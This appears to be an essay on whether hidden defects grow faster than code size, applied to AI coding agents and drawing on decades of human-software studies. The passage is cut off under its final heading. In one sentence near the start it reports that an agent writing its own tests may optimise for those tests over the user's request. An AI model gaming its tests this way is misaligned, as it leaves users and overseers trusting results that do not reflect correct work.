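# How hidden defects scale with the size of AI-generated software

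## Hidden defects and what faster-than-linear growth would mean

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and tests, and decides when a job is done. People now ask these agents to write whole programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents thirty such programs to write, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in a reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). They observe that agents produce more code than any developer can review, so automated tests become the main check on it.

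Suppose someone has carefully reviewed a 1,000-line program written by an agent and come to trust it. The same agent then writes a 100,000-line program, which nobody will read in full. If undiscovered defects grow in proportion to the code, the larger program has a hundred times as many, which is a problem a team can plan for. If they grow faster than the code, a team that judges large programs by its experience with small ones will underestimate the defects, and the error will increase with the size of the program.

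### Defects, failures and oracles

Software testers distinguish a defect in the code from the failures it may cause. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the outline for an international testing certificate, describes the usual sequence, in which someone makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the code (also called a fault or a bug), and the defect may cause a failure, meaning wrong behaviour when the program runs. Some defects cause a failure whenever the program reaches them, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. A single defect on a path that every user takes can cause thousands of failures, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of the number of defects.

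A hidden defect is one that remains in the code after its makers have run all their checks. Nobody can list a program's hidden defects, but some are found later, when outsiders test the program or people use it. The usual measure is defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a cloud application of 22,444 lines. In-house testing found 110 defects (4.90 per KLOC), and 2 more were found after release (0.089 per KLOC). Those 2 were hidden defects at release, and both arose in situations that the initial design diagrams had left out. There may well be other hidden defects, which neither density includes.

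Finding a defect by running a program requires an input that triggers a failure and a way to recognise the failure, which testers call an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Crashes are easy to recognise as failures because crashing is wrong for nearly every program. It is harder to notice that a payroll program underpays one employee in a thousand. That requires a precise specification, an older program to compare with or, if neither is available, a person who knows what the figure should be.

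*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways that passing tests can mislead when a coding agent writes both the program and its tests. The agent may optimise for the tests at the expense of what the user asked for. It may misread the specification and write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Or the code may be correct but the tests may cover only part of it, so that a later mistake in the untested part goes unnoticed.

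### The scaling exponent

A convenient way to describe how defects grow with size is a power law:

D = aL^b

Here D is the number of defects, L is the number of lines, a sets the overall level and b is the scaling exponent. If b = 1, defects grow in proportion to the code and defect density stays the same. If b is above 1, defects grow faster than the code (superlinearly), and if it is below 1, they grow more slowly.

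| Exponent b | Defects when code doubles | Defects at 10 times the code | Defects at 100 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 1.74 | × 6.3 | × 40 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 1.25 | × 2.38 | × 17.8 | × 316 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 31.6 | × 1,000 |

If an agent leaves 2 defects in a 1,000-line program and defects grow as L^b, where L is the number of lines, its 100,000-line program would have 200 defects at b = 1 and about 632 at b = 1.25. Defect density grows as L^(b−1), so at b = 1.25 the larger program would have a little over three times as many defects per thousand lines as the smaller one.

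Data from a narrow range of program sizes will rarely determine b. If one program is twice as long as another, an exponent of 1.25 predicts 19% more defects in the longer one than an exponent of 1 does. But a count of 25 defects typically varies by about 5, or 20%, through chance alone. Over a hundredfold range of sizes, the predictions differ by a factor of about three, so chance matters much less.

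One reason b might exceed 1 is that parts of a program interact. Ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred parts make 4,950, so if every pair were an equally likely place for a mistake, ten times the parts would bring 110 times the defects. Programmers usually divide code into modules so that most parts never interact, and the exponent would depend a good deal on how well an agent does this. Interactions also make checking harder. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a program's internal interfaces and shared assumptions multiply much faster than the tests of its individual features.

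### Defects put in, found and left

Hidden defects can grow faster than code even if the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, because checks may find a smaller share of the defects in larger programs. Suppose an agent introduces 10 defects per thousand lines at every size, and its checks find 95% of them in a program of 10,000 lines but only 85% in one of 100,000. If every defect found is fixed, 5 remain in the smaller program and 150 in the larger one, which is 30 times as many defects in 10 times as much code.

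| | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects put in | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| Defects found | 95 | 850 | 8.9-fold |
| Defects left | 5 | 150 | 30-fold |

Ten times the code has thirty times the hidden defects, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.48. But found defects fell from 9.5 to 8.5 per thousand lines, so the larger program would look slightly cleaner to somebody who saw only the found defects.

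This effect is limited because the share of defects that the checks missed, which rose from 5% to 15%, cannot pass 100%. If that share kept tripling with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach 45% at a million lines and 100% before ten million. After that, hidden defects could grow only as fast as the total number of defects the agent introduced. Worsening checks can therefore make hidden defects grow faster than linearly over a range of sizes, possibly a wide one, but the growth can stay superlinear at every size only if the agent makes more mistakes per line as the program gets bigger.

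Real projects also show a gap between found and remaining defects. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe data from two releases of a major commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the defects found in testing before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. They explain that a module with a high count before release may simply have been tested heavily, while one with a low count may have had little testing. Checking this would require knowing how much effort went into testing each module, and that information was not available.

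One way to estimate the share of defects that tests find is to plant some on purpose and count how many the tests catch. Sion and April did this with three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings and equipment loans, each with ten requirements. The agent's own programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, but its tests caught an average of 85.1% of the 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services. A second instance of the same model, which started fresh from the specification and read the code only afterwards, wrote tests that caught 95.4%.

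The differences between the services matter more for the question of size. The agent's tests caught 77.1% of the faults in the documents service, 84.7% in bookings and 93.3% in loans. The share they missed therefore varied more than threefold among services of similar scope, about as much as it did in the invented example over a tenfold change in size. Someone comparing one small program with one large one could easily mistake this sort of variation for an effect of size.

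### The expected number and the chance of at least one

Much of the evidence on agents comes as all-or-nothing scores, where a program either passes every test or fails. These scores drop steeply as programs get larger, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean that defects grow faster than linearly.

Suppose a program consists of n parts, and each part has a probability p of containing a defect. The expected number of defective parts is np, which grows in proportion to size. If the parts are independent, the chance that at least one of them is defective is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With parts of 100 lines and p = 1%, the two quantities behave quite differently:

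| Lines | Parts | Expected defective parts | Chance of at least one | Chance of a flawless program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 0.004% |

Even though density is constant here and b is exactly 1, the chance of a flawless program falls from nine in ten for the small program to about one in 23,000 for the large one. Someone who has seen an agent deliver nine clean small programs out of ten therefore has no reason to expect a clean large one. The drop is somewhat smaller if defects cluster in a few places, as the ISTQB syllabus says they usually do, because more programs then have no defects for the same average number.

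*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, reports two scores. The strict score is the share of its 200 tasks on which the rebuilt program passes every test, and it was zero for every model at launch. The looser score counts programs that pass at least 95% of their tests. Such scores can differ widely. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all of 100 tests 37% of the time and all of 1,000 tests almost never. In both cases, it would pass at least 95% of the tests more than 99.9% of the time.

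The same arithmetic applies to the share of functions (the small named units of a program) that contain a defect. *BioDefect* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sampled functions from bioinformatics software and found defects in about 31% of those with 10 to 20 lines and 72% of those with 40 to 80. If a longer function is treated as four short ones, each with a 31% chance of a defect, the chance of at least one defect is 77%, so a rise to 72% looks like constant or slightly falling defect density. However, the sample was built so that about half its functions are defective, whereas in a later version of the main program only 63 of 941 were. Oversampling defective functions inflates the ratio of defective to clean functions at every length, in the simplest case by the same factor. In the sample, that ratio rises 5.7-fold for a fourfold increase in length. If defective functions are rare in ordinary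 code, their share there would rise almost as steeply, which is faster than linear. The figures are therefore consistent with either roughly constant density or faster-than-linear growth.

Research on how long a task AI agents can complete faces a similar problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Doubling the task's length then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell geometrically with the number of steps across 10,664 recorded runs. At 95% reliability per step, an agent succeeds 66% of the time over 8 steps and 19% over 32. However, Ord later dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI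 Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish such a decline in the failure rate. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Average success is then 70% for one-hour tasks and 36% for four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate for all tasks would give 24% at four hours. The failure rate seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task help because they reveal how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao used such runs to reanalyse data from the research organisation METR, and the results for five frontier models pointed towards failure rates that rise within a task, under assumptions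 that cannot be verified from the data. In a newer release of the data, the answer depended on the source of the human completion times. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Similarly, separating the effect of program size on defects from that of difficulty would require experiments on the same program at several sizes.

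### Lines of code as a ruler

Lines of code are a poor measure of size. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) notes that a line count may include every line in the file or only those that make the compiler generate code. Tokens, the individual names, numbers and symbols in a program, would be a more exact measure, but counting them properly requires part of a compiler, so nearly all defect studies use lines. Fenton and Neil add that a line of assembly language, which is close to machine instructions, is not comparable in effort, function or complexity to a line of a high-level language.

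Another problem is that agents pad their code, which the SlopCodeBench benchmark measures directly. A program with 20 defects in 10,000 lines has a density of 2 defects per KLOC. If an agent writes the same program in 20,000 lines, with needless wrappers and long-winded checks, and makes no further mistakes, the density drops to 1 even though the program still has all 20 defects.

Padding can distort the exponent too. Suppose an agent's larger program does ten times as much as its smaller one and has ten times the defects, but twenty times the lines. Defects grew linearly with what the programs do, but the exponent measured against lines is 0.77, which makes the agent appear more careful on larger programs. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by plotting their results against the length of the reference program, which the agent cannot inflate. An exponent measured this way describes how defects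 grow with the size of the job, regardless of how much code the agent writes.

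## Human-written modules: do larger files have more defects per line?

Most research on code size and defects compares modules within a single program. A module can be a function, a file or a class (a unit that groups data with the functions that use it). Researchers usually find that larger modules have more defects than smaller ones but fewer per line, so the scaling exponent within a program's modules is below 1. They took several decades to reach this finding, partly because of how they plotted their data, and it is much weaker evidence about whole programs than it seems.

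### The search for an optimal size

In 1971 Akiyama published a linear formula relating a module's defects to its length. Fenton and Neil believe it was the first attempt to predict software quality from measurements of code, and many later formulas were also linear. Defect density can still vary with module length under a linear formula. If D = c + kL, where c is the number of defects every module has regardless of its length L, density is k + c/L, which falls as modules get longer. For example, with half a defect per module plus 10 per thousand lines, 50-line modules average 20 defects per KLOC and 500-line modules average 11.

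In a Fortran program of about 90,000 lines, Basili and Perricone (1984) found, to their surprise, that larger modules had fewer defects per line. The densities below come from Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023), and the module counts come from Malaiya's *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density* (2000).

| Module length (lines) | Modules | Defects per KLOC, all modules | Defects per KLOC, only modules with a defect |
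|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101–150 | 26 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Over 200 | 3 | 6.4 | 9.7 |

Only three modules had more than 200 lines, so the last row is probably based on only a few defects. The right-hand column also falls almost sevenfold, compared with 2.5-fold for the column beside it. This is because a 20-line module with at least one defect can't have a density below 50 per KLOC. Leaving out modules with no defects therefore makes short modules look worse than long ones, even if density is the same at every length.

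Other researchers found that density fell and then rose again as modules got longer. In 1990 Withrow examined 362 packages (a kind of module) from a military communications system written in the language Ada. Density was 5.4 defects per KLOC in the shortest packages, 1.8 in those of 161 to 250 lines and 8.3 in those above 1,050. Withrow concluded that the best length was about 225 lines, but the optimum differed a lot between studies. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists values from 25–80 executable lines to 877 lines, the latter for the programming language Jovial.

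In 1997 Les Hatton offered a psychological explanation for the U-shaped curve. As El-Emam and colleagues describe it, people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a programmer can keep all of a small module in mind. A larger module overflows into long-term memory, where recall is more error-prone, and beyond that point defects grow with the square of the size. Modules too small to fill short-term memory use it inefficiently and also have more defects per line. Hatton put the best size at 200 to 400 lines in any language. A year later he called any approach that splits systems into large numbers of small components "fundamentally wrong", although splitting programs into small parts is standard advice. In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil called the idea that a module should be neither too small nor too big the Goldilocks Conjecture.

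### The case against the U-shaped curve

El-Emam and colleagues argued that the downward part of the U comes from the arithmetic. Suppose that size has no effect at all and every module has two defects on average. A 100-line module then has 20 defects per KLOC and a 1,000-line module has 2. The density plot slopes steeply downwards although the number of defects never changes, because size appears on both axes, as L on the horizontal one and as 1/L on the vertical one. If defects and size are unrelated, a formula by the petrologist Felix Chayes gives the correlation between density and size:

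r ≈ −V_L / √(V_D² + V_L²)

Here V_L and V_D are the standard deviations of size and of defects, each divided by its mean. If the two are equal, the correlation between defects per line and size is −0.71 even when defects and size are unrelated.

The upward part appears if the number of defects grows slowly with size among small modules and faster than linearly among large ones. Density then has a lowest point, but the number of defects rises throughout, so a longer module is never safer than a shorter one. El-Emam and colleagues illustrated this with smoking. Lung cancer deaths rise steadily with packs smoked per day, but deaths per pack form a U with its lowest point at about 0.75 packs a day. A careless reader could mistake that for the healthiest amount to smoke.

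Malaiya objected that this argument assumes what it should prove. If a short module has as many defects as a long one, it really does have more of them per line. That seems right, and it matters here because the scaling exponent describes defects per line. The argument still holds against the practical advice, since a high density doesn't make a small module more likely than a large one to contain a defect. A high density also doesn't show that merging small modules would remove defects, and Malaiya says this still needs to be studied.

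Malaiya's explanation resembles the straight line with a constant. Some defects come from a module's interactions with other modules, such as wrong assumptions about them, and Malaiya assumes that every module has the same number of these. A second kind grows with the number of instructions, and a third with the number of instructions that each one can interact with. Fitted to Withrow's data, this model predicts about 0.12 defects per package regardless of length, plus 1.76 per KLOC, plus a part that grows with the square of the length. Density is then lowest at about 139 lines, well below Withrow's 225. The fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight averages.

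Hatton's theory also predicts a size threshold above which modules become much more defective. El-Emam and colleagues looked for one in two telecommunications systems written in C++ (83 and 174 classes) and a word processor written in Java (69 classes), counting only defects that had caused failures in use. They compared a model in which the chance of a defect rises steadily with size to one in which it starts rising only above a threshold. Adding the threshold didn't significantly improve the fit for any of four measures of size, and for two of them the best threshold was the size of the smallest class in the data. El-Emam and colleagues call the result unambiguous, which is too strong. Their samples were small and they recorded only whether a class had a defect, not how many it had, so they could easily have missed a moderate threshold effect.

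Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, read points off the plots published in the older studies and fitted the number of defects directly against lines. The exponent was about 0.5 for modules from an IBM product that Shen and colleagues had studied in 1985, and about 0.7 for Withrow's packages above 125 lines. But both plots leave out modules without defects, which were more than half of the total. These modules are mostly short, so leaving them out raises the short end of the curve and makes the exponent too low. In Withrow's grouped figures, which cover all 362 packages, density rises from 5.2 defects per KLOC in packages of 251 to 397 lines to 8.3 in those above 1,050 lines, so the exponent may well have been above 1 for large packages in that one system.

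Hatton's later model, in *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems*, has no optimal size either. In this model, the number of defects in a module is proportional to t log a, where t is the number of tokens and a is the number of different tokens. If a module ten times as long uses 200 different tokens instead of 50, it should have 13.5 times the defects, or 35% more per token. The model fitted data from a Fortran library and from Eclipse, a large programming tool, quite well. However, Hatton first averaged t log a over all modules with the same number of defects, which hides most of the scatter.

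### Following classes over time

Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of relative defect proneness*, avoided density plots. They followed about 5,200 classes in ten programs from KOffice, an open-source office suite, between April 1998 and January 2006. They counted a change as a defect fix if the developer's note contained "bug", "fix" or "defect", which gave about 10,400 fixes. In a sample of 100 notes, this rule agreed with manual classification 97% of the time.

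They used Cox models, which medical researchers use to study how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of an event such as death. Here the patient is a class, the event is a defect fix, and the characteristic is the size of the class, which can change with every edit. In simplified form, the model is:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × L(t)^β

λ(t) is the rate of defect fixes at time t, L(t) is the number of lines at that time, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that classes in the same program share. Dividing one class's rate by another's cancels the baseline and leaves (L₁/L₂)^β. So β plays the part of the scaling exponent, with the rate of fixes standing in for the number of defects.

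The exponents ranged from 0.41 for Krita, a painting program, to 0.84 for Kexi, a database tool. At these values, a class ten times as large needs fixes 2.6 to 7 times as often. For nine of the ten programs, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely below 1.

An earlier study of Mozilla by some of the same researchers gave a lower exponent, about 0.36. The rate of fixes rose 44% each time a class's size was multiplied by about 2.72 (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm), and ln 1.44 is about 0.36. A class ten times larger is therefore about 2.3 times as defect-prone overall, but less than a quarter as defect-prone per line.

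These differences can matter a good deal when deciding what to inspect. In an IBM database system with 185,755 lines and 7,824 known defects, Koru and colleagues found that inspecting 40,000 lines starting with the smallest classes would cover 2,394 more defects than starting with the largest, or 4.4 times as many. That works out at roughly 77 defects per KLOC in the smallest classes and 18 in the largest. Koru, Zhang and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion for Mozilla and Eclipse in *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship*.

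The survival models may underestimate the exponents for two reasons. First, they count a change that repairs several defects in a large class as one fix. Second, they compare classes with a similar number of earlier fixes. A small class that has already needed more than 25 fixes is probably unusually troublesome, so comparing it with large classes that have needed as many understates the effect of size.

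### Larger projects and later tests

Syer, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, reproduced the KOffice results and then applied the method to four much larger projects, the browsers Chrome and Firefox and the programming tools Eclipse and NetBeans. A single exponent no longer fitted, so they divided the files by length and estimated an exponent for each range. To model when defects entered the code, they also traced each fix to the change that had last modified the repaired lines.

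| Project | Small files | Medium files | Large files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1.66 (up to 116 lines) | 0.37 | −1.33 (above 1,097 lines) |
| Eclipse | 1.62 (up to 70) | 0.39 | 0.09 (above 148) |
| Firefox | 1.82 (up to 89) | 0.11 | −0.01 (above 403) |
| NetBeans | 1.74 (up to 35) | 0.61 | 0.07 (above 245) |

Syer and colleagues conclude that defect density rises with size among small files and falls among larger ones, forming an upside-down U. The rise is less certain for NetBeans, where the 95% interval for small files runs from about 0.4 to 3.1. Reading these figures as exponents for defect density is also a problem, because the analysis measures time by the number of changes to a file, however far apart they were. It therefore estimates the chance that one change introduces a defect. An exponent near zero means that a change to a very long file is about as likely to introduce a defect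 as a change to a moderately long one. If developers change long files more often, those files will still collect more defects. When Syer and colleagues used calendar time and defect fixes, as Koru and colleagues had, the exponents for files above roughly 100 lines were still well below 1, but the rise among small files was less consistent.

A simpler calculation for Eclipse also gives an exponent below 1, though closer to 1. In *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications*, Zhang, Tan and Marchesi (2009) found that Eclipse's file sizes closely follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. With the distribution they fitted to version 3.0, the largest 20% of files should hold about 70% of the code. Those files had 61% of the defects reported in the six months after release, the share an exponent of about 0.8 would produce. The same calculation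 gives exponents between 0.7 and 0.85 for the two earlier releases and for defects reported before release.

In some newer data, size matters even less. Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, studied 16 Java and Python projects. In most of them, the modules with known defects made up about 16% of all modules and held about 20% of the code, so they were only slightly larger than average. In four projects, including the data analysis library pandas, defective modules made up 32% of modules and held 68% of the code, so they were about twice the average size. The datasets contain only defects that some test can expose, and may miss many others. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, examined 23 systems to see whether size explains why other properties of a class,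 such as its number of connections to other classes, correlate with defects. For most of these properties, the answer varied from system to system.

### Found defects and hidden ones

Nearly all of these exponents are based on defects that somebody found, and there is reason to expect that people find a smaller share of the defects in large modules. El-Emam and colleagues note that high test coverage is hard to achieve for large classes. Jones points out that a mistake causes a failure only if the program runs the code that contains it. About 17% of statements in C are if-statements, which make the program skip some code under certain conditions. If they were spread at random, 83% of one-statement functions would contain none, but only 16% of ten-statement functions would. Code in short functions therefore runs more often, which gives users more chances to notice its defects.

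As with whole programs, hidden defects could grow faster than found ones if people find a smaller share of the defects in larger modules. Suppose a 100-line class has 1 defect on average and a 1,000-line class has 10, and people find 80% of the defects in the small class but only 50% in the large one. The exponent is then 0.8 for found defects, as in Eclipse, and 1.4 for hidden ones. Nobody has measured how the share found varies with module size in these projects, so the exponent for hidden defects could be above 1 even where the exponent for found defects is below 1.

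### From modules to whole systems

Knowing the exact exponent for modules is not enough to determine how defects grow with the size of a system. Suppose a system has N modules, and a module with L lines has aL^b defects on average. The total number of defects is N times the average of aL^b, and the total number of lines is N times the average of L. If the system grows by adding modules with the same spread of sizes, both averages stay the same, so defects and lines both grow in proportion to N and the overall defect density is constant whatever the value of b.

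Take a system with 90 modules of 100 lines and 10 modules of 1,000 lines, and let a 100-line module have one defect on average. With the Mozilla exponent of 0.36, the system has about 113 defects in 19,000 lines. A system with ten times as many modules of each kind has 1,130 defects in 190,000 lines. If b were 1.5, the figures would be 406 and 4,060, which is far worse but still a tenfold increase. The exponent matters only if the modules themselves get longer:

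| Exponent within modules | Defects with ten times as many modules | Defects with every module ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | × 10 | × 2.3 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 10 |
| 1.5 | × 10 | × 31.6 |

Eclipse grew almost entirely by adding modules. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, it grew from 6,729 files to 10,593 and from about 797,000 lines to 1.3 million, while the average file length rose only from 118 lines to 123. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of each release to within 10% by multiplying its number of files by 114, the average file length they expected based on 18 other Java systems. When software grows this way, defects per line could fall with file size without falling as the whole system grows.

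The calculation also assumes that a module of a given length has as many defects in a large system as in a small one. It may have more in a large system, because it can interact with more modules and there is more code that its programmer doesn't know. In the formula, a would then increase with the size of the system, and total defects would grow faster than linearly even with b below 1. Studies within one program can't detect this, since all their modules belong to a system of the same size at any given time. The survival models also cancel out the baseline rate, where the effect would appear. Comparing the ten KOffice programs doesn't help much. Developers made about 2 recorded fixes per thousand lines in Kexi and about 62 in Krita, and across the ten programs the rate has no clear relation to total size. Detecting an effect of system size would require comparing many more systems over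 a much wider range of sizes.

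## Human-written systems: from thousands to millions of lines

Two large datasets on whole systems cover a wide enough range of sizes to look for such an effect, and they disagree. Capers Jones, a consultant who studied thousands of software projects (not Derek Jones of the Shape of Code blog), estimated that large systems have far more defects for their size than small ones. Coverity, which sells a tool for finding mistakes in source code, scanned hundreds of open-source projects and found little sign of this, but it counted very different things from Jones.

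### Jones's power law

Jones measured size in function points, a score that combines a program's inputs, outputs, data files, types of query and interfaces to other programs. Function points describe what a program does, so they don't change if it is padded with extra lines or written in a different language. *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) compares a C version of a program, with 65 defects in 2,000 lines, to a Java version with 50 defects in 1,000 lines. The Java version has fewer defects but looks worse when they are counted per line.

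Jones's rule of thumb for defects appears in Modern Analyst's *Software Sizing During Requirements Analysis*:

D = F^1.25

F is the number of function points, and D is roughly the number of defects that people will find over the software's life, most of them before release. A program of 100 function points would have 316 defects and one of 10,000 would have 100,000, so defects per function point rise from 3.2 to 10. Jones warns of a "significant margin of error" and gives no fitted curve or confidence interval. The data behind such rules came from consulting work on more than 12,000 projects at over 600 companies and 30 government organisations. These projects are not a random sample. *The Economics of Software Quality* also draws on lawsuits in which Jones and Bonsignour served as expert witnesses.

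The rule doesn't fit Jones's other figures very well. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) reports that the highest number observed in applications of 10,000 function points is about 7 defects per function point, compared with the rule's 10. For a project of 1,000 function points, he assumes 5 per function point. An increase from 5 to 7 over a tenfold increase in size gives an exponent of 1.15, which is probably too high because it compares a typical value with a maximum.

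The figures for a single size also vary a good deal. For 1,000 function points, the rule gives 5.6 defects per function point, while an example in *Software Quality Metrics* has 3.8. Jones's *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* gives only 2.2 for a worst-case project with a novice team, although it puts the US average at 5. That worst case, like several tables in the other articles, is output from his commercial estimating tool rather than a measurement. The exponent of 1.25 is best read as an experienced consultant's judgement that density rises with size, with little precision in the second decimal place.

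Jones also counts many defects other than coding mistakes. Of the average 5 defects per function point, 1.75 arise in coding, 1.25 in design and 1 in requirements. Another 0.6 are in documents such as user manuals, and 0.4 are "bad fixes", new defects that programmers add while repairing old ones. Some requirements and design mistakes end up in the code, such as the Y2K problem, which Jones traces to a corporate requirement to save storage space. But mistakes in manuals don't, and Jones gives no separate exponent for code.

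### Defects put in and defects removed

Jones says that defects are also harder to remove from large systems. If so, hidden defects grow faster than introduced defects as systems get larger. Jones measures this by defect removal efficiency, the share of all known defects that a team finds before release. The US average was about 85% in 2011, and individual projects ranged from below 80% to about 99%.

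Jones's articles don't give this share for each size of system, and the secondhand evidence is thin. Citing one of Jones's books, Kelly writes in *Final roundup of facts from Capers Jones* that packaged software above 100,000 function points usually has a removal rate below 90%. That doesn't show a decline with size, since the average for all software is 85%.

The table below therefore combines Jones's rule for how many defects are introduced with assumed removal rates within the observed range. It uses 50 lines of code per function point, the ratio in Jones and Bonsignour's tables.

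| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Defects put in (Jones's rule) | 316 | 5,623 | 100,000 |
| Share removed before release (assumed) | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Defects left | 16 | 562 | 15,000 |
| Defects left per KLOC | 3.2 | 11.2 | 30 |

The large system has 100 times the code of the small one, 316 times the defects put in and about 950 times the defects left. That corresponds to an exponent of 1.49 for hidden defects, of which 1.25 comes from Jones's rule and 0.24 from the tripling of the share missed, from 5% to 15%. If the defects put in were exactly proportional to size, the same removal rates would still give an exponent of 1.24. A modest decline in the share of defects removed, from 95% to 85%, therefore raises the exponent about as much as Jones's rule raises it above 1.

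The absolute numbers in the table are less useful, because most of the defects that remain at release are not coding mistakes. In Jones's averages, teams remove 95% of coding defects but only 77% of requirements defects. Of the 0.75 remaining defects per function point, only 0.09 come from coding. At 50 lines per function point, that is 1.8 coding defects per KLOC out of a total of 15.

Removal efficiency also depends heavily on how long one waits for users to report defects. In Jones's example, a team finds 90 defects before release, and users report 2 in the first 30 days and 10 in the first 90. The team's efficiency is 98% by a common convention that counts 30 days of reports, and 90% by Jones's, which counts 90 days. Jones adds that less than half of a year's reports usually arrive in the first 90 days, so the team's efficiency after a year would be below 82%.

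Waiting longer doesn't make small and large systems comparable either. *Predicting software defect potentials*, julaine.ca's notes on a book by Jones and Bonsignour, reports their view that users find a smaller share of the remaining defects in large applications, mainly because they use fewer of the features. If so, a large system's removal efficiency would look better than it is, and user reports would understate how much hidden defects increase with size.

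### What Coverity's scans found

Coverity's tool is a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. It looks for patterns that are nearly always mistakes, such as using memory after releasing it. It can't check whether a payroll program pays people correctly, but it applies the same checks to every project, whatever its size or number of users. The developers' own checks had missed many of the defects it flags in a project's first scan, so these defects are a reasonable sample of certain kinds of hidden defect.

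Coverity's *2008 Open Source Report* covers about 250 projects, ranging from 6,493 to just over 5 million lines of code. It describes a "strong, linear relationship" between a project's size and its number of flagged defects. Size accounted for 72% of the variation in that number between projects, or 80% on logarithmic scales, which suit such a wide range better.

A strong linear relationship doesn't mean the exponent is 1. If defects grew exactly as L^1.25 and project sizes were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, a straight line would still account for 99% of the variation. Coverity cautions that the correlation does not imply a higher defect density in larger projects.

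In Coverity's report, the plain average of the projects' densities at first scan was 0.348 flagged defects per KLOC, while a weighted average was only 0.253. Coverity doesn't name the weights, but they are almost certainly line counts, because 13,329 flagged defects at 0.253 per KLOC works out to about 53 million lines, close to the 55 million that Coverity says it scanned. The lower weighted average therefore means that larger projects tended to have lower densities.

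This gap allows a rough estimate of the exponent. If project sizes follow a lognormal distribution, as the files in Eclipse do, and density varies with size as L^(b−1), then:

weighted average ÷ plain average = e^(σ²(b−1))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project size. The smallest project, the largest and the mean of 425,179 lines all fit a σ of about 1.25, which gives b ≈ 0.8. The figures from the latest scans, after developers had repaired thousands of defects, give almost the same b. The estimate is crude, and about 13% of the flagged defects were false alarms. But if b were 1.25, the weighted average would have been nearly 50% higher than the plain one, and it was 27% lower.

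Later reports divided projects by size. IT Business Edge's *Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Better than Industry Average* lists these densities from Coverity's 2012 report:

| Size of project | Open source, defects per KLOC | Proprietary, defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million lines | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Over 1 million lines | 0.75 | 0.66 |

If the typical project in the upper band is four times as long as one in the lower band, the exponent is about 1.38 for open-source code and 0.71 for proprietary code. Coverity attributed the difference to how open-source and proprietary teams work and when they adopt formal testing, but chance may also explain part of it. The *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published by Synopsys after it bought Coverity, gives a margin of ±0.09 for average densities across thousands of projects. The average for a single size band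 could be off by considerably more because it covers far fewer projects.

The pattern above a million lines also changed between 2012, when proprietary projects of that size had a lower density than open-source ones, and 2013, when open-source projects did better at every size (Coverity, 2014). The Linux kernel, one of the largest projects in the data, had a density of 0.61 in more than 8.5 million lines, about the same as the open-source average. Its density in an earlier scan was 0.62 in over 7 million lines, according to Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*.

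Data from the estimating firm QSM also go against Jones. QSM's *Finding Defects Efficiently* graphs 100 IT projects and shows average defect density falling as projects get larger, and more steeply when size includes code that the project left unchanged. This is compatible with the Eclipse study by Zhang, Tan and Marchesi, although QSM found the combination puzzling. That study put over 60% of the defects in the largest 20% of files, but those files should also hold about 70% of the code. Unlike Coverity, QSM relied on the defects each project reported, so the decline could also come from larger projects finding or recording a smaller share of their defects.

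### Why large systems might be worse, and why they might look better

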